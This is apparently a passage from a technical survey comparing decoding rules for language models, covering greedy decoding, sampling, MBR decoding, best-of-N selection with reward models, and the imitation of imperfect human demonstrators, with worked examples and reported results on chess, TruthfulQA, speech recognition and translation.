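Most recent experiments compare greedy decoding with sampling and do not compute the mode. On tasks with short answers, greedy decoding tends to do better, as we would expect from the results for classifiers. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model reached 73.21% accuracy on MMLU with greedy decoding and between 68.77% and 71.79% with two sampling methods. On POPE, which tests whether models report objects that are not in an image, greedy decoding beat sampling for all four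 models tested.

For longer reasoning, *Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025) sampled as usual but took the most probable token whenever that token's probability was below 0.3. Most of the reported changes in accuracy were gains, of up to about 3 percentage points. This suggests that the model's probabilities for unlikely tokens are less reliable at these uncertain steps, since otherwise there would be no obvious reason to sample less there. The gains were smaller for larger models, which have fewer such steps.

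Repetition is a characteristic failure of greedy decoding in long outputs. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) used greedy decoding with 1.5-billion-parameter models on two sets of mathematics problems. Between 26% and 32% of the outputs did not finish within the token limit, and most of these repeated the same sequence of tokens.

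A model can repeat itself even when its probabilities are right. Suppose that after each "very" in a text, another "very" follows with probability 0.6 and the text ends with probability 0.4. Samples from a perfect model contain 1.5 further repetitions on average, but greedy decoding from the same model never stops. The mode is to end at once, with probability 0.4, so greedy decoding's search error is harmful here. To tell whether the trained models repeat for this reason or because their probabilities are wrong, one would have to compare those probabilities with how real solutions continue.

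*The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (Novosad, 2026) comes closer to separating the sources of loss in speech recognition. Its recognizer had a word error rate of 6.02% under greedy decoding. Using the correct transcript to pick the best of 16 candidates would have reduced the rate to 4.44%. Eleven methods that picked among the candidates using the recognizer's own information, including the rule that minimizes expected errors under its probabilities, brought no significant improvement.

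Novosad then used RoBERTa, a separate language model, to assign probabilities to the candidates, and chose the transcript with the lowest expected number of character errors. On new recordings, with 128 candidates each, the word error rate fell from 5.96% to 5.42%. Better rules had not helped with the recognizer's own probabilities, so much of the recoverable loss seems to have been model loss. The gap to the best candidate overstates that loss, because even someone who knew the true probabilities could not always tell which of two similar-sounding transcripts is correct.

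## What if the reward is not about matching the data?

With a label-matching reward, the true distribution and the reward formula together determine the best output. But if the reward depends on the output itself, for example on whether an answer is true or a chess move wins, the distribution describes only what people tend to produce, and common outputs need not be good.

### The same probabilities with opposite best outputs

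An output reward is the same whichever answer the data contain, so $p$ drops out of the expected reward, leaving $V(\hat y\mid x)=r(x,\hat y)$.

*Tuning computer vision models with task rewards* (Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2023) studies adding colour to black-and-white photographs, among other tasks. Suppose a certain kind of dress is pale blue in 70% of the training photographs and bright red in 30%. Red is the better output for a user who wants vivid pictures, and blue for a user who wants muted ones, although $p$ is the same for both users.

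No rule that uses only the photograph and $p$ can serve both users well. Suppose each user's preferred colour earns a reward of 1 and the other colour earns 0. If the rule picks red with probability $\pi$, its regret is $1-\pi$ for the user who prefers red and $\pi$ for the other. These add up to 1, so at least one user has a regret of 1/2 or more, however much data the model was trained on.

If software can measure the reward of each output, the model only needs to propose candidates, and the software can pick the one with the highest reward. The problem is harder when nobody can measure the reward at the time the system answers, as with the truth of an unfamiliar claim. Imitation data then help only if the people who produced them (often called demonstrators) tended to produce good outputs.

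As Huang and Yuan note, samples from a perfect model have the same distribution as the demonstrators' outputs, so they are equally good on average. The model's mode can be better than that average or much worse.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that sampling also has a limit. If every demonstrator is equally likely to answer each input, the expected reward of sampling is the average of the demonstrators' rewards, which cannot exceed the best demonstrator's. To beat the best demonstrator, the decoder must favour some outputs over others. Lowering the temperature favours the more probable outputs, which helps only if they also earn higher rewards.

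### When people choose better outputs more often

A simple model of imperfect demonstrators makes this true. Suppose they choose each output with probability

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\beta r(x,y')}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly the reward influences them. At $\beta=0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they almost always choose the best output. One output is $e^{\beta(r-r')}$ times as probable as another, where $r$ and $r'$ are their rewards. For any $\beta$ above zero, the output with the higher reward is therefore more probable, and the mode is reward-optimal.

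The mode can be the best output even when the demonstrators are very poor. If one output out of 100 has reward 1, the rest have reward 0 and $\beta=1$, demonstrators choose the good output only 2.7% of the time. They choose each bad output about 1% of the time, so the mode is the good output and has reward 1, while sampling gets an average reward of 0.027.

Taking logarithms gives $\log p(y\mid x)=\beta r(x,y)+\text{constant}$. Under this assumption, Huang and Yuan's proposal to interpret a model's raw scores as utilities would be correct for complete outputs.

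Greedy decoding can still fail because it chooses the first token by the total probability of all outputs that begin with it. Suppose one output with reward 1 begins with A and ten outputs with reward 0 begin with B. At $\beta=1$, the total weights are $e\approx2.72$ for A and 10 for B, so greedy decoding starts with B and gets reward 0. It chooses A only if $\beta$ exceeds $\ln 10\approx2.30$.

Zhang and colleagues use a different model of noise, in which a single expert chooses at random with probability $\rho$ and otherwise chooses the best output. With ten options and $\rho=0.8$, the expert picks the best one with probability 0.28 and each of the others with probability 0.08. The most probable output is always the best one, so a model that always picks it can outperform the expert it learned from.

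### When habit also affects the choice

People also repeat what is familiar or popular. Let $p_0$ be the probability with which they would choose an output if its reward had no influence. Then

$$p(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

and the mode need not have the highest reward. Suppose a wrong answer has $p_0=0.8$ and reward 0, and the right one has $p_0=0.2$ and reward 1. The right answer becomes the mode only when $0.2e^{\beta}>0.8$, which means that $\beta$ must exceed $\ln4\approx1.39$.

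| $\beta$ | Probability of the wrong answer | Expected reward of sampling | Reward of the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1 |

At $\beta=1$, people give the right answer twice as often as they would from habit alone, but the mode is still wrong, so sampling earns more reward than choosing the mode. Lowering the temperature makes the wrong answer more likely, because raising $p$ to a power amplifies the effects of both habit and reward. The odds in favour of the wrong answer rise from about 1.5 to 1 at a temperature of 1 to about 4.7 to 1 at a temperature of 1/4.

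Dividing $p$ by $p_0$ would leave only the effect of the reward, but the data do not determine $p_0$. The same odds of 1.5 to 1 would arise if habit favoured neither answer and the more common one had a reward 0.39 higher. The two explanations fit the data equally well but lead to opposite choices of answer. Choosing between them requires other information, such as checks on some of the answers or knowledge of who gave them.

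Estimating the demonstrators' skill is one way to get such information, but it is harder when they are all weak. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) trained a model to score demonstrators' expertise. When the true levels ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the estimates were off by less than 0.004. When they all lay between 0.05 and 0.15, the estimates were off by about 0.1 on most tasks, and only 43% to 78% of the demonstrations that the model classed as optimal were optimal. A second stage of training corrected most of these mistakes.

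### Chess players who make different mistakes

Chess is a convenient test because the data record which moves people played, while the reward is winning. Zhang and colleagues started with about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained three models, using only games between players rated below 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the text of a game one character at a time, without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

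To get a rating, each model played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program. At a temperature of 0.001, which is almost greedy decoding, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. At a temperature of 1, they did not surpass the best players in their training data, as the theorem on sampling predicts.

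The next table shows how temperature affected the moves of the model with the ceiling of 1000. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after each move.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Moves that matched Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% |

The average gain of about 2 percentage points came mostly from a small number of positions, in some of which the gain exceeded 5 points. Zhang and colleagues explain this as a majority vote that removes individual players' blunders. Suppose that in some position two players each find the right move 40% of the time, but one otherwise plays blunder A and the other plays blunder B. In their combined games, the right move has a share of 40% and each blunder 30%. The right move is therefore the most common overall, even though each player most often plays a blunder.

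The vote is only approximate here because the model writes each move character by character. Decoding at a very low temperature can therefore miss the most popular move, just as greedy decoding can miss the most probable longer text.

Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling at low temperature beats the best demonstrator exactly when the model's most probable output does. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not meet this condition and failed to surpass the best of those players. They attribute this to stronger players differing less in their mistakes. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 with random errors added, but a player rated 1500 does not play like one rated 2000 with random errors added. In positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of games, the moves did vary less as the rating ceiling rose.

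This evidence is limited because it comes from only three models. The two successful models both stopped at around 1500, so a network of this size without access to the board may be unable to play much better. Training a larger network on the same games would help distinguish between the two explanations.

In a follow-up study, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) controlled the demonstrators' errors. They invented facts about fictional entities and simulated experts who each knew only a fraction of them and replaced the rest with randomly chosen errors. A GPT-2 model trained on text from 100 experts, each right about only 20% of the facts, answered more than 80% of questions correctly with greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts. About 20 experts agree on each true fact, while the other 80 spread their answers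 over many false ones. If 30 of those 80 had shared one false belief, it would have been the most common answer.

Abreu and colleagues recognize that people often make the same errors, but propose that a model can still surpass them if they write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each always right in their own field and always wrong in the other's, and each writes 90% of the text on their own field. On an equal mix of legal and medical questions, each person is right half the time, while even sampling from a model of their combined text is right 90% of the time. This does not contradict the theorem that limits sampling, which assumes that both people are equally likely to answer each question.

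In their experiments, accuracy rose as the simulated experts kept more closely to their own subjects, and became nearly perfect with enough experts. But they again drew the experts' errors separately, so they did not test what happens when many experts hold the same false belief.

Even a model that learns from a much stronger player may not rank the best move first. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) starts from Chessformer (unrelated to Zhang and colleagues' models), a network trained to imitate a program that searches ahead. Without search, the network always plays its top-ranked move, so it loses strength whenever a better move ranks lower. The study therefore trains it further on game results.

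### Misconceptions that people share

If many people make the same mistake, a majority vote preserves it. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. It calls a false answer an imitative falsehood if the answer has high probability under the distribution of the training text. Such an answer could be optimal if the task were to guess what people say, but the task in *TruthfulQA* is to say something true.

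The models answered by greedy decoding, and human judges checked the answers. The largest GPT-3 model did best when given a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. It was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant.

Larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model described what a mirror is, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The habit model predicts this pattern when $\beta$ is low, because a model that fits the training text better is more likely to give the popular answer.

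Small models might have scored better by saying little, since the scoring counted "no comment" as truthful, and the larger models did give more informative answers. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they could not avoid the question. The questions could also have targeted weaknesses specific to GPT-3, since Lin and colleagues had discarded some candidate questions that it consistently answered correctly. However, the GPT-Neo/J models, which were not used in this selection, showed the same trend. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. These checks make imitation the most likely explanation for many of the errors, although they do not rule out every other weakness.

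The trend with size has since reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 post by the benchmark's designers, reports that the most capable models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now often score highest. It recommends a version with one true and one false answer per question. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models approach the human baseline on this version. Developers train these models further after maximum-likelihood training, so their scores do not show that imitation alone has stopped producing falsehoods.

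High scores can also come from clues in the wording. TurnTrout (2025) showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the old multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The two-answer version reduced this problem but did not remove it. Namjoo and colleagues trained a classifier on six features of the answers, such as length and number of negations, and it picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy, again without the questions. After they removed the pairs that most helped the classifier, its accuracy on the remaining 476 of 790 pairs was 52.2%, close to chance.

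In newer tests, some models still choose a familiar answer over the correct one. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula much like the habit model, in which the odds of a wrong answer depend on how often its associations occur in the training text. In the paper's main test, a model reads a description that fits two similar scientists except for one decisive fact, and must name the right one. The table shows the error rates on 2,925 questions.

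| Model | Errors with little or no reasoning | Errors with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.1% |

(Gemini helped to write the questions, so its result is hard to compare with the others.)

Missing knowledge explains only some of these errors. In 36% to 80% of them, depending on the model and setting, the model correctly answered separate questions about the decisive fact for both scientists. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, no model had an error rate above 3.4%.

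The names' popularity does not explain the errors either. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of the questions, but every model made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models instead follow associations between a person and a particular award, institution or field. They could not measure how often such associations occur in the models' training data, so they did not show that frequency caused the errors.

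## Can a different decoding rule recover the reward-optimal output?

A decoder can take the reward into account by generating several outputs and choosing among them. With a label-matching reward, minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding uses the model's own samples in place of the unknown correct answer. With an output reward, best-of-$N$ selection scores each sample separately, usually with a learned reward model. Both methods can recover much of the reward that greedy decoding loses, but errors in the reward or the model's probabilities limit the gain.

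### MBR decoding step by step

The expected reward of an output is an average over all the possible correct answers. There are usually too many answers to add up, so MBR decoding estimates the average from samples:

1. Draw $N$ outputs $y^{(1)},\dots,y^{(N)}$ at random from the model.
2. Treat each of them as a possible correct answer.
3. For every candidate output $h$, compute the average reward $\hat V(h)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N r(h,y^{(i)})$.
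4. Return the candidate with the highest average.

The candidates are usually the same $N$ samples. With exact-match reward on final answers, this procedure is a majority vote.

In the two-symbol example, 25 samples in exact proportion to the probabilities would contain 11 eight times, 10 seven times and 00 ten times. Under per-symbol reward, the candidate 10 scores half a point against each 11 and each 00, and a full point against each 10. Its average is $(4+7+5)/25=0.64$, compared with 0.46 for 11 and 0.54 for 00. MBR decoding therefore returns 10, the reward-optimal output.

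MBR decoding selects 10 whenever 11 and 00 each make up less than half of the samples. These proportions vary randomly, so a small number of samples can easily give the wrong output. The expected per-symbol reward is 0.56 with 3 samples, 0.62 with 25 and 0.638 with 101, compared with 0.46 for greedy decoding.

MBR decoding can only return an output from its list of candidates. If the list came from beam search that kept two partial outputs, it would contain only 00 and 11. The decoder would then tend to choose 00, with an expected reward of 0.54, and drawing more samples to score the candidates would not help. In the earlier example with three equally likely answers, 110, 101 and 011, the best output is 111, which the model never produces. Choosing among samples therefore always gives an expected reward of 5/9, instead of the 2/3 that 111 would give.

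For some rewards, the decoder can build the best output instead of choosing one of its samples, as Tomov and colleagues did with sets of answers. Under per-symbol reward, taking the most common symbol at each position gives 111 here. This method needs a formula for the best output, which rarely exists for ordinary text. For translation, the formula Tomov and colleagues use gives a list of numbers representing an average meaning, not a sentence.

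*Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks* (Jinnai, 2025) credits Goel and Byrne with proposing MBR decoding for speech recognition in 2000, using beam search to generate the candidates. Kumar and Byrne applied it to translation in 2004. Later work found that random samples work better than beam-search outputs, partly because beam search returns only highly probable outputs. These often differ by a word or two, so averaging over them gives a poor estimate of the expected reward.

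MBR decoding with random samples also avoids the empty translations that exact search for the mode often returns, because empty translations are rare among the samples and have almost nothing in common with the others.

### What it costs

Comparing $N$ candidates with $N$ samples takes $N^2$ reward evaluations. For 100 samples that is 10,000, or 4,950 if the reward is symmetric and the decoder skips comparing a sample with itself. These evaluations are fast when the reward counts matching symbols, but many current translation metrics are neural networks that take much longer to run.

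Several methods reduce the computation required. Jinnai notes that faster algorithms need only on the order of $N\log N$ evaluations. He also recommends starting with a few samples and doubling the number until the same output is selected twice in a row.

The decoder can also discard weak candidates first. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) drew 128 translations and, in some experiments, kept the best 32 according to a quality-estimation model. Such a model rates a translation from the source sentence, without a reference translation. If the decoder then compares only those 32 with one another, it needs $128+32^2=1{,}152$ evaluations instead of $128^2=16{,}384$.

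The decoder can avoid pairwise comparisons for some rewards. Suppose the reward is an inner product, $r(h,y)=\alpha(h)\cdot\alpha(y)$, where $\alpha$ turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. The average reward of $h$ is then the inner product of $\alpha(h)$ with the average embedding of the samples. The decoder computes that average once and compares each candidate with it, so the computation grows in proportion to $N$.

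Daheim and Gurevych reduce the number of comparisons by treating the rating of a scientific paper as the uncertain quantity when choosing a review of it. They score each candidate review against every possible rating and weight each score by the rating's probability. With 100 candidates and ten ratings, this takes 1,000 evaluations. They also tried a cautious rule that maximizes the reward in the worst plausible case, but it could make the output worse by favouring generic text.

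### How quickly the estimate improves

A standard argument shows why more samples help. Fix a list of $K$ candidates and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from its expected value, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every candidate's average is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2N}}$$

of its expected reward under the model. The chosen candidate's expected reward is then at most twice this amount below that of the best candidate on the list. To halve the bound, the decoder needs four times as many samples. For 100 candidates, 1,000 samples and $\delta=0.05$, the possible loss is about 0.13.

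This argument requires the decoder to draw the samples independently of the candidates. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, study the usual case in which the same samples serve both purposes. They state that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}+\frac{36}{N}\sqrt{d\ln d}+2\,\mathrm{WD}(p,q).$$

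The first two terms shrink as $N$ grows. The first falls at the rate $1/\sqrt N$ and dominates for large $N$. The result assumes that the reward is an inner product of embeddings of length $d\ge4$. Ichihara and colleagues point out that leading translation metrics such as COMET do not have this form.

The last term does not depend on $N$. It contains the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn the model's distribution $q$ into the true distribution $p$. Here, two texts are close if every output earns nearly the same reward against both. A model that writes "large" where people write "big" is therefore close to $p$ under a reward based on meaning, even if it never produces the exact sentences people write.

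The proof also requires the best output to be among the candidates, because one step relies on the chosen output having at least as high a sample average as the best one. The example with 110, 101 and 011 shows that the bound can fail without this condition. Per-symbol reward is an inner product, and the Wasserstein distance is zero with a perfect model. The bound would therefore shrink to zero as $N$ grows, but the regret stays at $2/3-5/9=1/9$.

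Even when it applies, the bound is too loose to choose a sample size. With embeddings of length 768 and $\delta=0.05$, the bound requires about 35,000 samples to guarantee a regret below 0.1, even for a perfect model. Ichihara and colleagues also show that with enough samples their bound for MBR decoding is lower than their bound for finding the mode. This does not prove that MBR decoding has less regret, because the two bounds use different rewards and they did not show that either bound is tight.

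If the model is wrong, more samples only give a more precise estimate of the wrong average. Jinnai gives the example of a model that tends to produce sentences that are too short. MBR decoding then chooses a typical output from that model's distribution, so its choice also tends to be too short.

### Speech recognition

Jinnai's experiments needed far fewer samples than the theory suggests. He tested six recognizers on LibriSpeech, a collection of read English, using BLEU rather than word error rate as the reward because MBR decoding tends to inflate the score it maximizes. The table shows word error rates.

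| Recognizer | Greedy decoding | Beam of 20 | MBR, 4 samples | MBR, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 6.7% | 8.5% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| Whisper medium | 8.7% | 5.9% | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| Distil-Whisper large-v3.5 | 4.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| S2T small | 4.5% | 4.2% | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| SeamlessM4T large | 3.5% | 6.3% | 4.0% | 3.7% |

For the four Whisper models, four samples were enough for MBR decoding to beat greedy decoding and beam search. Going from 8 to 64 samples lowered the large model's error rate only from 3.0% to 2.9%. The other two recognizers did worse with four or eight samples than with greedy decoding, though Jinnai describes MBR decoding as competitive for them overall.

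The medium Whisper model had a higher error rate under greedy decoding than the small one. This suggests that greedy decoding sometimes produced very bad transcripts, and that MBR decoding did better partly by avoiding them.

When Jinnai added background noise as loud as the speech, MBR decoding with 64 samples reduced the large model's error rate from 8.1% to 5.7% on part of LibriSpeech and from 11.7% to 9.8% on speeches from the European Parliament. But on AMI, which consists of recorded meetings, it raised the error rate from 38.0% to 56.8%. Many AMI utterances are only a few words long, and most of the harm occurred on those shorter than six words. Samples such as "yeah" and "yes" have no overlap under BLEU, so the decoder has almost no basis for choosing between them.

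MBR decoding also failed to help Wav2Vec 2.0, a recognizer that makes a separate prediction for each short stretch of audio. Its probabilities were so concentrated that random sampling returned the greedy transcript every time. Raising the temperature enough to get different samples made the transcripts much worse.

On 1,000 recordings without added noise, the large Whisper model had an error rate of 4.2% with greedy decoding and 3.3% with MBR decoding. Picking the best of the 64 samples for each recording, which requires knowing the correct transcript, would have given 1.3%. As with Novosad's recognizer, no decoding rule could close the whole gap to 1.3%. Two other methods for choosing among the samples, both using separate language models, did worse than greedy decoding, with error rates of 4.3% and 7.3%.

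### Choosing the right comparison

The AMI result shows that MBR decoding depends on a reward that differs between similar outputs. Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection*, found the same problem in a task where a language model marks the errors in a translation and labels each as major or minor. In one of their examples, Llama 3.3 assigned a log-probability of $-2.86$ to a wrong set of marks and $-10.84$ to the human annotator's marks, which made the wrong marks about 2,900 times as probable.

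The standard score for this task is an F-measure over the marked characters. If one annotation marks no errors, any annotation that marks something scores 0 against it, however small the error. Lyu and colleagues replaced this with a measure that falls gradually as two annotations differ more. For a 40-character translation with no errors, the F-measure gives 0 both for marking three characters as a minor error and for marking the whole text as a major error, while the new measure gives about 0.96 for the first and 0 for the second.

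They tested four language models with 16, 64 or 256 samples. With enough samples, MBR decoding with the gradual measure marked errors significantly more accurately than choosing the most probable annotation or the most common one. When they used the marks to rank translations or translation systems, MBR decoding generally did as well as those two methods or better. The clearest gain was therefore on the measure that the decoder maximized, here computed against human annotations. They then trained a model on the annotations that MBR decoding had chosen, so that greedy decoding could produce similar ones without sampling.

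Some rewards also change when the output and the answer are swapped. If the reward is the share of output words that occur in the answer, the output "the cat" scores 1 when the answer is "the cat sleeps soundly", but the output "the cat sleeps soundly" scores only 0.5 when the answer is "the cat". *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) combines both directions. It also gives adjustable weight to how similar each candidate, and each sample it is compared with, is to the others overall.

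Sakai and colleagues tried many settings of these weights in 12 translation tests with 256 samples per sentence. Adding the reverse comparison generally lowered scores on BLEU and chrF, which compares short runs of characters. It raised scores on BERTScore, which compares embeddings of words, although very high weights reduced the gain in some tests. They note that BERTScore is the same in both directions. The reverse comparison therefore adds no new information, and the gain must come from how the method rescales and combines the scores. They evaluated each setting with the same metric that the decoder maximized, so the gains may not reflect better translations.

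### Choosing the best of N

MBR decoding favours outputs that resemble many others, so it does poorly when the correct answer is uncommon. In the earlier example, the correct answer has probability 0.3 and a single wrong answer has probability 0.7, so a majority vote among five samples is right only 16% of the time. If software could check each answer, at least one of the five samples would pass with probability $1-0.7^5\approx0.83$.

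Best-of-$N$ selection draws $N$ samples, scores each one separately and returns the highest-scoring one. It needs only $N$ evaluations because it does not compare samples with each other, so it suits output rewards such as whether a program passes its tests. It requires a way to score outputs, and when no exact check exists, developers usually train a reward model on human ratings or preferences.

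In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025), Tan, Mitani and colleagues used a quality-estimation model with about half a billion parameters to choose among translations by Qwen2.5 models. Four bilingual annotators rated English–Japanese translations of 50 text segments for each model size. The professional reference translations averaged 73.5.

| Model size (parameters) | Rating of one sample | Rating of the best of 1,024 |
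|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

The gains were largest for the smaller models. They were measured against a single random sample at a temperature of 1, so the gain over greedy decoding may be smaller. For a fixed amount of computation, a larger model with few samples was usually the better choice. An exception was the 14-billion-parameter model, which matched a single sample from the 72-billion-parameter model on several automatic metrics when it used about eight samples.

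The results differed for English–Icelandic, where neural metrics rose steadily as $N$ grew but BLEU fell for every model except the largest. Many of the chosen translations mixed in words from unrelated languages such as Chinese, and neither the quality-estimation model nor the neural metrics penalized this properly. When a model rarely produces a good translation, a larger sample gives it more chances to produce a bad one that the scorer overrates.

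### Why more samples can make the result worse

Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are correct, and a reward model scores them 0.9. It scores wrong outputs 0, except for 0.1% of all outputs, which are wrong but score 1. Best-of-$N$ returns a correct output only if the sample contains at least one correct output and none of the overrated ones, which has probability $0.999^N-0.899^N$.

| Number of samples | Probability of a correct output |
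|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 44 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 |

The first few samples will likely include a correct output. After about 44, each extra sample does more harm than good because it raises the chance of including an overrated output.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general version of this result. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's average squared error on the model's ordinary outputs. For rewards between 0 and 1, and once $N$ is large enough, the regret is at most a constant times

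$$\frac{C\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

The number $C$ measures how rarely the model produces good outputs. If 10% of its outputs are correct and the goal is to match a system that gives only those, $C$ is 10. The first term falls as $N$ grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good output.

The second term grows because selection favours the reward model's errors. Best-of-$N$ can return an output $y$ only if at least one of the $N$ samples is $y$, which has probability at most $N\,q(y\mid x)$. Selection can therefore make any output up to $N$ times as common, including outputs with inaccurate reward estimates. The average squared error on the selected outputs can rise to $N\varepsilon^2$, and the average absolute error to $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the regret grows at this rate, up to logarithmic factors.

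They propose a more cautious method that limits how much selection can favour any output. It returns outputs with probability proportional to

$$q(y\mid x)\,\max\{0,\ \hat r(x,y)-\lambda\},$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score. A setting $\beta$ determines the threshold $\lambda$ and how cautious the method is. In the example above, $\beta=0.05$ gives a threshold of about 0.41. Correct outputs then become about 9.9 times as common as before and the overrated ones about 11.9 times, so the method returns a correct output with probability 0.988. Drawing more samples does not reduce this figure.

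The experiments compared the two methods on Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, using up to 8,192 samples per question. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to ordinary sampling on grade-school math problems (GSM8K) and competition math problems (MATH).

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, cautious method | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, cautious method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
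| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

With the smallest reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 8,192 answers on GSM8K was worse than choosing one at random. With the better reward models, best-of-$N$ still worked well with this many samples. The comparison somewhat favours the cautious method, because the table reports its results at the best value of $\beta$ but reports best-of-$N$ without tuning $N$. Many of the differences between the methods were also not statistically significant.

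### When the metric rises and the translation does not improve

MBR decoding has a similar weakness when its reward is an automatic metric that stands in for human judgment. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, measured the effect on English–Chinese translation with 20 candidates per sentence. COMET and BLEURT are neural metrics trained to predict human ratings. Higher scores are better for all four metrics in the table.

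| Decoding rule | chrF | BLEU | COMET | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 43.23 | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 |
| MBR with BLEU | 42.99 | 44.34 | 87.17 | 72.79 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 |

Using a neural metric as the reward raised that metric and lowered the others shown here. Using BLEU as the reward did not raise BLEU. COMET and chrF moved in opposite directions on about a third of the sentences, and these sentences caused most of the disagreement.

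We need human ratings to tell whether the translations got worse, because BLEU and chrF penalize a good translation that uses different words from the reference. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, human ratings rose sharply while BLEU hardly changed for some models.

Kovacs and colleagues collected such ratings for six language pairs, with 400 source segments each, translated by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. Choosing translations with a single neural metric, by MBR decoding or by quality estimation, did not generally improve on greedy decoding and was significantly worse in several cases. But other neural metrics scored these translations higher than the greedy ones, so evaluating with a different metric is not enough if it misses the same errors.

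In one example, a Chinese customer asks whether a parcel has been sent, and the seller replies that it has not but can go out in the afternoon. MBR decoding with the metric MetricX chose a translation saying that the seller did not have the item in stock. This translation scored better on MetricX than the greedy translation, but the human rater gave it 11 penalty points and the greedy translation only 1. When MetricX is used for MBR decoding, it compares each translation only with the other samples, not with the source sentence, so a fluent mistake that many samples share can score well.

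Earlier studies found that people preferred MBR translations to greedy ones. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came mainly from better fluency and style, and that current models already write fluently under greedy decoding. This would help explain why Tan and colleagues found the largest gains for their weakest models, although their comparison with random samples probably contributed to that result.

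Combining metrics worked better. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates by each of several metrics and chose the one with the best average rank. Human raters rated these translations significantly better than greedy ones. Different metrics tend to have different flaws, so a translation that ranks high because of a flaw in one will usually rank lower on the others.

The problem also affects public comparisons of translation systems. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) presents automatic rankings for an annual translation competition and warns that they might favour systems that use MBR decoding or quality estimation to choose their outputs. The official ranking was to use human ratings instead.

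## What does training on the reward change?

A decoder that chooses outputs to maximize the reward has to generate and compare many of them every time someone uses the model. Reward tuning moves this work to training, where it changes the model's probabilities so that greedy decoding returns an output with a high reward. But the probabilities then no longer describe the data, and the model becomes specialized for one reward.

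### The gradient of the expected reward

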